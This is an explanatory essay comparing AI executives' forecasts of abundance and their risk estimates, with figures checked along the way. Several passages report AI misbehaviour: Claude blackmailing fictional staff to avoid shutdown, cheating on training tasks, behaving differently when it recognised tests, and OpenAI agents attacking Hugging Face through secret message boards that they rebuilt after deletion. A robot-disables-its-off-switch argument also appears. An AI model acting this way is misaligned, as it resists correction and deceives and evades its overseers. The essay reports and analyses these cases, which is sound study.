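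Critics found the tone misleading. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarised the thesis as "AI is all upside". The economics newsletter Faster, Please!, though sympathetic, cautioned in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* that Altman had a stake in the matter and meant to persuade.

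Altman also acknowledged risks. He predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, and proposed that the world first solve the alignment problem and only then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. But his example of misalignment was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling, and he did not mention that he had once thought misalignment might kill everyone.

Altman's commercial interests were also larger than in 2015. In a September 2025 post, he described a plan to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts, AI might cure cancer or tutor every student on Earth, and that nobody should have to choose between the two, "so let's go build". He ended the post by promising ideas about how to finance the plan. He also has a commercial interest in the abundant energy he forecasts, because he invests in Helion,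 which is trying to generate power by nuclear fusion.

Altman's forecasting record is mixed. In 2021 he expected that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, and they do. In 2022 he wrote that Helion was on pace to get more energy out of fusion than it put in by 2024, but it had not done so by the end of that year.

In interviews, Altman still discussed risks, though usually less extreme ones. In October 2025, he said he was more worried about AI accidentally influencing people than about AI deliberately taking over (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). That December, he said on television that he worried about misuse and the speed of change (Fortune, 2025).

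### Altman in the first half of 2026

In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) reported that the suspect had written about his fear that AI would lead to human extinction. Altman responded that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and that society was perhaps going through its largest change ever. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* was wary of this concession, remarking that Altman "excels at reassuring you that he is on your side".

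Two weeks later he published *Our principles* (2026), which commits OpenAI to democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* noted that *Our principles* barely mentions AGI. Unlike in the essays of the previous two years, Altman expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He could also imagine having to give up some of people's freedom to use AI in exchange for more resilience.

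In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), calling for an international organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, including "slowing frontier development when needed". They also wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* found this awkward given the company's own goals, the first of which is to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki's answer was that people will need AI's help to solve alignment. If so, the same method would make AI both safer and more powerful, and the outcome would depend on which happens faster.

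Altman's support for limits on AI is a bigger change than his return to worried language. In 2015 he told Musk that nobody could stop AI, and in 2021 he called the coming changes "unstoppable". Someone who believes that has little reason to ask for limits. By June 2026 he thought governments should be able to slow development, and in November he asked for limits on superintelligence itself.

### Musk's reasons for founding xAI

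In 2023, Musk reached the same conclusion about OpenAI that Altman had reached about Google in 2015. When Musk launched xAI that July, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it well.

He also had a theory of how to make AI safe. In an April 2023 television interview, he said that an AI that tries above all to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because we are an interesting part of it. But an AI that valued humans only as a subject of study might keep just a few of them, or experiment on them as scientists do on mice.

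### Musk's changing percentages

| Date | Setting | What Musk said |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Remark to staff, reported in *Rolling Stone* | A 5 to 10% chance of *success* in making AI safe |
| May 2023 | *Wall Street Journal* conference | A small but not zero chance that AI annihilates humanity |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | About 10 or 20% that it ends humanity, in agreement with Hinton |
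| October 2024 | Investment conference in Riyadh | Perhaps 10 to 20% that it "goes bad" |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | 20% chance of "annihilation" |

Musk's estimates of disaster appear to fall from at least 90 per cent to 20, but they are not directly comparable because they refer to different outcomes. The 2017 remark was about making AI safe, and AI could be unsafe without killing everyone. The figure of 10 to 20 per cent appears in two rows, once for AI that "goes bad" and once for AI that "ends humanity", which is a narrower outcome.

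Musk's later estimates of the risk from AI either rose or stayed the same. He called the risk small shortly before he launched xAI, and put it at 10 to 20 per cent once the company was raising billions. Both statements could describe the same belief, since some people would call 10 per cent small. None of his figures has a time limit, and he didn't explain how he arrived at them, though his reference to Hinton suggests that he may have borrowed one.

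Musk did change how he framed the number. In 2014 he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. By 2024 he was presenting the risk as the less likely outcome of a good bet, and in Riyadh he said that AI would most likely be great.

### Universal high income

Musk first made his main forecast of abundance in November 2023, in a conversation with Rishi Sunak in London after Britain's AI safety summit. He predicted that eventually no job would be needed, although people could work for personal satisfaction. Everyone would have a "universal high income" rather than a universal basic income, which covers necessities. In December 2025 he wrote that there would be no poverty and so no need to save money.

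He expects machines to produce so much that it will hardly matter who pays. In an April 2026 post, he favoured cheques from the federal government and argued that they wouldn't cause inflation because AI and robots would increase output much faster than the money supply grew.

The reasoning is sound in principle. If the amount of money rises by 10 per cent and the quantity of goods by 20 per cent, while people spend at the same rate, prices fall by about 8 per cent. But a high income for everyone would require far larger increases. Giving 250 million adults, say, $100,000 a year would cost $25 trillion annually, more than seven times what Altman's fund would have paid. The entire US economy produced about $30 trillion in 2025, and the money supply, by a common measure, was about $22 trillion. If the government created the money for these payments, it would more than double the money supply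 in the first year, and output would have to more than double that year to keep prices steady.

A government could instead tax the owners of the machines, but then it would need a plan like Altman's, with tax rates, assessors and measures to stop companies from leaving. The two proposals differ mainly in ownership. Altman's plan would give people shares they could keep, while Musk's would make them depend on a yearly government decision, at a time when employers no longer needed their work and they had lost the power to strike.

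Musk has a large financial interest in this forecast, since Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. At the November 2025 meeting where Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for him worth up to about $1 trillion, he told them that Optimus would eliminate poverty. He may well believe this, but he was speaking to investors who were judging how much Optimus was worth.

### Did the warnings fade as the companies grew?

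The charge is partly right about Altman's essays. In 2015 he explained at length how AI could kill everyone, but he did not do so in any of his major essays of 2021, 2024 or 2025. The 2021 essay was about taxes, which excuses the omission. The later ones were about superintelligence, and he wrote them when OpenAI needed enormous amounts of capital.

The dates don't fit a steady decline, however. Altman had already left extinction out in 2021, when OpenAI had no famous product. He made his "lights-out" remark and signed the extinction statement in 2023, during ChatGPT's first boom, as Microsoft was investing billions. In 2026, with the company larger than ever, he began to ask for ways to slow down. Musk's percentages also didn't fall as xAI grew.

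Altman has offered an innocent explanation for becoming calmer. In *Our principles* he recalled that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, and called this "a misplaced worry". OpenAI concluded from the episode that it should release systems gradually and learn from what happened. This explanation deserves some weight, because people should change their minds when their fears don't come true. But trial and error works only when people can survive the errors, and GPT-2 was too weak to test the 2015 argument, which concerned machines more capable than people.

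Altman has stressed the danger of concentrated power more consistently than any other, from the founding interview in 2015 to the essays of 2026. This danger is also the most commercially convenient for OpenAI, because the remedy is to give as many people as possible access to AI, which the company sells. In *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026), OpenAI described abundance as part of its mission and as "the economic engine that drives our business". Fear of extinction, by contrast, gives a company reasons to delay products. Altman's calls for a brake in 2026 are therefore better evidence of real concern than his warnings about monopoly, though a brake that requires international agreement doesn't restrict OpenAI until governments agree to it.

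## Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis: scientific benefits and stated risks

Amodei and Hassabis both did research in neuroscience before they ran AI labs. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Both men's forecasts of abundance start with medicine, whereas Altman's start with falling prices and Musk's with robots. Amodei has written long essays on the benefits and the risks, and has put a number on the chance of disaster. Hassabis makes most of his forecasts in interviews and declines to give a number.

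Amodei's interest in faster medicine is partly personal, because the cure rate for the illness that killed his father rose from 50 to roughly 95 per cent within a few years, according to Fortune (2025).

### What Amodei means by powerful AI

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, described what could happen in the five to ten years after someone builds "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. AI would count as powerful if it:

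- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and programming
- can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments
- can work on a task for days or weeks, asking for clarification where necessary
- can run as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person

Amodei summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. It doesn't need a body, so it is easier to achieve than the "high-level machine intelligence" in the AI Impacts surveys, which must also do physical work.

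Amodei doesn't think such a system would transform the world within days. He argues that extra intelligence can be useless when something else limits progress, just as hiring more pilots doesn't help an air force that has run out of planes. Cells grow at a fixed speed, and particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Chaotic systems are hard to predict, the law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits. He expects AI to find ways round many of these limits eventually, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments.

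His estimate for biology has four steps:

1. A few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress. Most are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines.
2. A shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. The same few people often make several of them, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.
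3. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI researchers could pursue them all at once.
4. AI could therefore make them at least ten times as fast, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would require progress at least a hundred times as fast as normal. However, running more experiments at once produces more results without making the first one arrive any sooner, so a single year leaves little time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

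### His forecast for cancer

Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for several decades. Amodei infers that human scientists would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI, and that AI could do it within a decade.

If the death rate fell by 2 per cent a year, it would be 64 per cent lower after 50 years and 87 per cent lower after 100 (0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13). Amodei thinks reductions of 95 per cent or more are possible, but at that rate a 95 per cent reduction would take 148 years. To achieve it in ten years, AI would have to speed progress up about fifteenfold, not tenfold.

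Advances in biology are also only part of the reason death rates have fallen. Fewer people smoke and doctors find tumours earlier, and powerful AI can't make the benefits of giving up smoking arrive ten times sooner. Amodei admits that he used no rigorous method to make his medical forecasts and that they will almost certainly be wrong in the details.

Amodei's list also includes preventing Alzheimer's disease, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. However, much of that gain came from a fall in child deaths, which cannot happen again on the same scale. Demographers have estimated that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, because people who would have died of cancer would die of other causes. Amodei recognises that doubling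 the lifespan would require treatments that slow ageing itself. He adds that it may be impossible to confirm the doubling within the decade.

### Growth and poverty

Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease, because intelligence can't overcome corruption and weak institutions as readily as it can solve technical problems. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. In his "dream scenario" for the economy, developing countries grow by 20 per cent a year, about twice the rate several East Asian economies reached in the late twentieth century. Half of the growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technology.

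Amodei says that 20 per cent annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years, and lift much of the rest of the developing world above the present US level of about $75,000. The table gives figures for checking this claim, assuming that the growth is per person. The figure for sub-Saharan Africa is Amodei's, and the others are approximate.

| Income per person now | After ten years at 10% | After ten years at 20% |
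|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa, $2,000 | $5,200 | $12,400 |
| India, $2,700 | $7,000 | $16,700 |
| Brazil, $10,000 | $25,900 | $61,900 |
| China, $13,000 | $33,700 | $80,500 |

Africa would need just over ten years to reach China's current level, and longer if its population kept growing. China would pass the current US level, but Brazil wouldn't, and India would remain far below it.

Amodei's forecast has since become broader. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalled suggesting that growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year may be possible, but did not mention that the 20 per cent was a dream scenario for poor countries. He also wrote of a century of "scientific and economic progress" in a decade, although his original claim covered only biology and medicine. For a rich country that normally grows by 2 per cent a year, a century of economic progress in ten years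 means growth of about 22 per cent a year. He has published no argument for such growth as detailed as his argument about biology.

### Hassabis and radical abundance

Hassabis uses the term "radical abundance" for a world in which AI has removed most scarcity. He expects this to come from solving what he calls root-node problems, whose solutions make many others solvable. Cheap energy from fusion or better solar panels, for example, would make it affordable to turn seawater into drinking water, and countries would have less reason to fight over energy or water. He said on American television in April 2025 that the end of all disease might be within reach in about a decade.

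In an interview with the *Guardian* that August, Hassabis said that AI would be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and perhaps ten times faster. The speed is fairly clear, since a century of change would take a decade, but the size is ambiguous. Income per person in Britain roughly doubled between 1760 and 1860. Ten times that *increase* would make people eleven times as rich, which requires growth of 27 per cent a year for a decade. Ten *doublings* would make them about a thousand times as rich. Hassabis probably meant neither, only that the change would be very large.

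He also said that sharing the gains fairly was more of a political question. Unlike Altman, who proposed a fund in 2021, he did not explain how people without work would get any of the abundance he predicts.

Hassabis has also said that humanity is in the "foothills of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI makes technology advance too fast for people to foresee what follows. Nobody can test this claim, because it doesn't say how far away the singularity is. He is more cautious when he gives dates. On stage with Amodei in Davos in January 2026, he gave about an even chance of AGI by the end of the decade, while Amodei expected it within a year or two. Hassabis thought natural science would be harder to automate than programming or mathematics, because someone has to test a new compound in a laboratory.

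### Experiments and trials take time

Amodei says powerful AI would be a virtual biologist that designs experiments and runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants. This is his reply to the many biologists who have long doubted that AI can do more than analyse existing data, much of which is poor. The reply holds only if there are enough robots and assistants, and millions of virtual biologists would at first have to share the laboratories that human biologists already use.

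If experiments and trials take up half of a project's time, even instant thinking can only make the project twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, they must take up no more than a tenth of the time. Amodei relies on running more projects at once, which should work for unrelated diseases. It wouldn't help with five discoveries that each depend on the one before and need two years of animal tests, because the tests alone would take ten years.

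Amodei's evidence that talent is the bottleneck also relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks like a missed opportunity now, but biologists worked out its purpose by matching sequences within it to viral DNA, which required large DNA databases that didn't exist in the 1980s.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/*d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation between patients. A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with a *d* of 0.8 needs only 25. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators cleared in nine months, as a fast success. He thinks a pace of about one year per drug is realistic.

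Although the Covid-19 vaccines worked extremely well, Pfizer's trial enrolled more than 40,000 people because researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the virus. Testing safety also requires many participants, since researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a side effect that affects one in a thousand. Regulators first cleared the vaccines for emergency use, during a pandemic in which governments had paid for doses in advance.

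The history of CRISPR is less encouraging. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could use it to cut DNA at a chosen point, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it, for inherited blood disorders, eleven years later, in late 2023. By Amodei's reasoning, the treatment should have arrived faster because it works very well. Its US list price is about $2.2 million per patient.

### Why some economists expect much less

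Amodei names the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised the concern that data and social obstacles could leave very smart AI with little to add, though he doubts either fully holds this view. A simple calculation shows why economists worry about such bottlenecks. Suppose AI can do half of the economy's work for free but can't speed up the other half, and people need the products of both in fixed proportions. If every worker moves to the slow half, total output doubles and then stops growing. Growth of 20 per cent a year for ten years would multiply output by 6.2, which would require the part AI can't speed up to be less than a sixth of the economy.

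Amodei expects that part to shrink, because AI would help design robots and then control them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly companies could build and deploy those robots, which an essay about intelligence can't settle.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted a far smaller effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years companies could profitably hand over about 4.6 per cent of the economy's work to AI, saving around 15 per cent on that work. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade. His estimate relies on experiments with early chatbots and leaves out new scientific discoveries, so it does not refute Amodei's forecast about AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners, but it does show how much that forecast depends on such AI arriving.

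Amodei's two essays also differ on jobs. In 2024 he expected people to keep a useful economic role even a little after powerful AI arrived, by specialising in whatever AI did relatively badly. In January 2026 he warned that this logic starts to fail if AI is thousands of times more productive than humans, because even the small costs of dealing with a human worker could exceed the benefit. He repeated his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The forecast of abundance could still hold, but people would be less likely to share in that abundance through their wages.

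### Results in science so far

None of the large forecasts is due yet. In 2024, Amodei expected the medical advances in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036, if powerful AI came soon.

AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can do in months what would have taken people centuries. In 2022, DeepMind published predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins. Hassabis often says that working out a single shape could take a doctoral student several years, so AlphaFold did the equivalent of up to a billion years of student work. The US drug regulator approved 50 new drugs in 2021 and 50 in 2024. Drugs take about ten years to develop, so it was too early to see the full effect, but making one step of research almost effortless had not visibly sped up the whole process.

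Rentosertib is a drug for a fatal lung disease. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule, and says it took about 18 months to go from target to molecule. Human testing began in 2021. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The result is promising, but the trial was small and the drug still needed larger ones.

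In January 2025, Hassabis hoped that Isomorphic Labs would have drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. The company missed that date, and a year later he expected the first trials by the end of 2026.

AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the best engineers he knew were handing it almost all of their programming. AI's progress in both fields has stayed well ahead of its progress in medicine since then. This pattern fits Amodei's account of what limits intelligence and Hassabis's expectation about the natural sciences. It gives little reason to think medicine will soon advance as fast.

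### Amodei's five classes of risk

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. In it, he asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

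| Risk | What could happen | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI systems pursue aims of their own and overpower people | Training on written principles, inspecting models' inner workings, monitoring, transparency laws |
| Misuse for destruction | A lone attacker makes a biological weapon with AI's help | Filters on AI models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, faster vaccines |
| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses AI for surveillance, propaganda or autonomous weapons | No advanced chips for China, firm limits on democratic governments too, scrutiny of AI companies |
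| Economic disruption | Mass unemployment, and fortunes large enough to control politics | Better data on jobs, philanthropy, progressive taxes |
| Indirect effects | Rapid change harms people in unexpected ways, such as dependence on AI | Help from AI systems that people have good reason to trust |

Amodei argues that few people who can make a biological weapon want to kill millions, and that AI could change this. Someone who can make a dangerous virus today is probably a highly trained biologist with a career to lose. AI could give the same ability to an angry person with no training. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Amodei thinks the best objection is that most violent people lack the patience for months of laboratory work, but he considers this weak protection because a single patient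 attacker would be enough.

The limits that slow down cures hardly apply to biological attacks. An attacker doesn't need a clinical trial or a regulator's approval, and a virus spreads by itself, while governments have to organise vaccination. If Amodei is right about what holds medicine back, some of the harms could arrive years before the largest benefits.

### Against fatalism and dismissal

Amodei rejects the view that disaster is inevitable, calling it false and self-fulfilling. The usual argument for that view, which extends the one Altman made in 2015, is that power helps with nearly every task, so AI trained on many tasks will learn to seek power in general, eventually at humanity's expense.

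Amodei objects that this treats a plausible story as proof and assumes that an AI system pursues a single goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead learn many humanlike characters from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among these. This only partly reassures Amodei, because some of the characters are bad. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or take a moral idea to an extreme and conclude that people deserve to die because they eat animals.

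Others dismiss the danger, arguing that AI systems, like robot vacuum cleaners, do what their makers train them to do. Amodei, who understands this to be LeCun's view, responds with experiments. When researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible, and models from other companies often did the same. In another experiment, Claude cheated on training tasks after being told not to, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic stopped the cheating from leading to wider bad behaviour by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it helped the researchers.

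Critics call such experiments artificial. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real training tasks. Testing before release may also miss the resulting problems, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise a test. When researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it no longer treated the test as one, its behaviour got worse. These results show that misalignment can happen, but not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, which is what Amodei and the fatalists disagree about.

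Amodei himself thinks misalignment is neither inevitable "nor even probable" on theoretical grounds alone, but that the risk is real. He says humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called the essay good in many respects and entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

Quartz was more suspicious, describing the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Some of the remedies do benefit Anthropic, such as keeping chips from China, which holds back its rivals there at little cost to Anthropic. Others are expensive. The filters that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models, and the company's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Amodei also lists AI companies among the actors that might seize power, which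 is an odd warning for the head of an AI company to publicise.

In January 2026 Amodei considered it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. He wanted to deny them chips and use the resulting lead of a few years to build AI more carefully. By September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", he was asking the whole industry to coordinate on its pace.

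### A 25 per cent chance of what?

Amodei gave his best-known estimate on 17 September 2025, at a conference in Washington. Jim VandeHei, chief executive of Axios, asked for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75 per cent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

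The figure is the top of a range. Axios reported in September 2026 that Amodei had put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent, and he gave the same range for the collapse of civilisation in an interview that year. None of these phrases means extinction, although Axios defined p(doom) in 2025 as the chance that AI "destroys humanity". Amodei also gave no time period.

Amodei's two percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for a future that is only disappointing. It would be strange to believe this, and he probably split the possibilities in two just because someone had asked him for a number on stage. In an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, *Anthropic's Chief on A.I*, he wondered whether the good ending and some of the subtle bad ones might be quite close together. If they are, people could disagree about which one they got.

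A 25 per cent total chance of things ending very badly also fits Amodei's view that misalignment is not probable. If his five classes of risk were independent and equally likely to end very badly, each would need only a 5.6 per cent chance to produce that total (1 − 0.944⁵ is about 0.25). Amodei hasn't published a breakdown, so listeners can't tell whether he worries more about rogue AI or about dictators.

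### Why Hassabis won't give a number

Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that he has no p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, because a number would imply a precision that doesn't exist. He called the risk "non-zero" and probably not negligible. Like Amodei, he also expects enormous benefits from AI.

Because Amodei gives a number, people can see whether his estimate changes with the evidence and compare it with his conduct, which they can't do with Hassabis's answer. Suppose that the bad outcome would kill everyone, and that Anthropic's work lowers its probability from 25 to 24 per cent. That would save 80 million lives in expectation, and building AI would look defensible. If Anthropic instead raises the risk by one percentage point by joining the race, expected deaths rise by 80 million. Amodei argues that the company lowers the risk, and critics can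 ask him by how much.

Events can't do much to check the number. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent, another puts it at 1 per cent, and no catastrophe happens. The first person gave that outcome a 75 per cent chance and the second gave it 99 per cent, so it favours the second estimate by only about 1.3 to 1. If a catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to compare the estimates.

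Hassabis is right that false precision does harm, because people repeat numbers without their conditions. Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is for extinction alone, while Amodei's 25 per cent also covers other outcomes, so Amodei may well think extinction less likely than Hinton does. Axios set the two figures side by side, which makes Amodei look like the more pessimistic of the two.

However, a person can admit to being very unsure and still give a number, as Hassabis's co-founder Legg did in 2011. "Non-zero" rules out almost nothing, and "not negligible" could mean 1 per cent or 40 per cent. Sundar Pichai, Hassabis's superior at Google, was similarly vague when he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", as Axios reported. Vague wording is also safer for executives of a listed company because it rarely makes headlines, but listeners learn little more from it than they could already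 infer from Hassabis's signature on the 2023 extinction statement.

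## Industry leaders who reject the extinction warning

Hassabis calls the risk of catastrophe "non-zero", but Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said there is none, at least for this decade. "There is 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world," he said of 2030 in a September 2026 interview, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*.

Executives who reject the extinction warning make two different claims. Yann LeCun says today's AI is not nearly powerful enough to threaten humanity. Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen say AI will transform the world but won't kill everyone. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence within a few years, much sooner than the typical researcher in the AI Impacts surveys expected machines to match people at every task.

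Some remarks that sound like rejections of the warning don't rule out a serious risk. Lovely's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk* quotes Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, saying in 2023 that AI tools are "much more likely to help us and save us" than to destroy us, which someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could also believe.

### Huang's zero per cent

Huang was responding to Jacob Coxon's claim that AI developers believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The short deadline makes Huang's position easier to defend. In 2023 the median researcher surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.2 per cent over four years, so a researcher who disagrees with Huang about the risk by 2060 could still nearly agree with him about 2030.

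A probability of exactly zero is a much stronger claim than 0.2 per cent, because no evidence could change the mind of someone who believed it. New evidence multiplies a person's starting odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Huang probably meant that the chance is too small to discuss.

Huang told CBS that predictions of extinction are "not grounded in science", but he offered little argument about how AI works. He gave his fullest explanation in a 2023 *New Yorker* profile that Lovely excerpts, where he compared AI to a microwave oven and said, "All it's doing is processing data." That is true, but it doesn't settle what a system can do with the data. He also said at the time that no AI should be able to learn "without a human in the loop". Recursive self-improvement, which several of Nvidia's customers are now pursuing, would eventually violate that condition.

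Huang's argument about the law is stronger. He thinks existing rules on product liability and unauthorised entry are enough, and that talk of doomsday helps AI companies avoid them. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said of companies that want a slowdown, according to Financial Express. A company that dwells on its AI's strange powers can indeed make a failure of supervision look unavoidable. Labs that slowed down together might also need an exemption from competition law. But Amodei's proposals, such as independent evaluators inside the labs, would add to a company's duties.

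The best reply to Huang is that liability only deters a company from causing losses it could pay for, and that nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it listed its shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. If a court valued each life at $10 million, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, and Anthropic's shareholders could lose at most a fifth of that.

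CBS asked Huang why Americans should trust him on safety when Nvidia profits from AI. He answered that the company's success depends on the safe deployment of AI products. That gives Nvidia a reason to prevent accidents that would deter customers, but it also has a reason to oppose a slowdown. Data centres brought in $89 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Nvidia has also invested in a company on the other side of the argument, as one of the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

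### What LeCun thinks today's AI lacks

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about AI's risks. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about extinction.

LeCun disputes three assumptions generally made by people who fear losing control of AI: that it will be able to plan and act competently in the world, that it will have aims that conflict with ours, and that we won't be able to switch it off.

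LeCun argues that language models, the technology behind chatbots, have no real understanding of the world and no common sense, and that making them bigger won't produce human-level intelligence. He dismissed Amodei's "country of geniuses" as "complete BS", according to the French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. In lectures he has supported his argument with a formula. A language model writes one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of introducing an error the answer can't recover from, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is still correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is 37 per cent after 1,000 pieces and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

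The formula is right, but it assumes that errors are permanent. If a model notices and repairs nine errors in ten, its chance of getting through 10,000 pieces without a lasting error rises from 1 in 22,000 to 37 per cent. Models have become much better at checking their own work, and recent events are hard to reconcile with LeCun's low opinion of them. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they coordinated through secret message boards and rebuilt the boards after OpenAI deleted them, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. LeCun could still be right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, but an AI system evidently doesn't need a deep understanding of the physical world to do damage through computers.

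LeCun said in 2023 that the fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", as Taylor reported. He thinks the urge to dominate evolved in some animals and isn't necessarily connected with intelligence. Chess programs, for example, play better than any human but have no such urge.

Stuart Russell, who later signed the extinction statement, answered this argument in a public exchange with LeCun in 2019. In his example, a robot's only reward is 1 point for fetching coffee, and there is a probability *p* that a person will switch it off first. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it can disable them without a penalty. However small *p* is, a robot that maximises its reward will disable the person, even without an urge to dominate. LeCun replied that nobody would be foolish enough to build such a robot without also penalising it for harming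 people. A penalty larger than *p* does solve this simplified problem. The remaining disagreement is about whether engineers can think of every penalty a much more capable system would need, and whether training would reliably instil them.

LeCun's preferred design makes that question more pressing. He wants to replace language models with systems that predict the consequences of their actions and choose the actions that best satisfy built-in objectives and guardrails. He thinks these systems would be easier to control than chatbots. They would also be more like Russell's robot, because they would search for the best way to reach a goal.

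LeCun said in 2023 that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He compared worrying about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. Engineers did make jets very safe, but they learned a lot from crashes that killed only the people involved.

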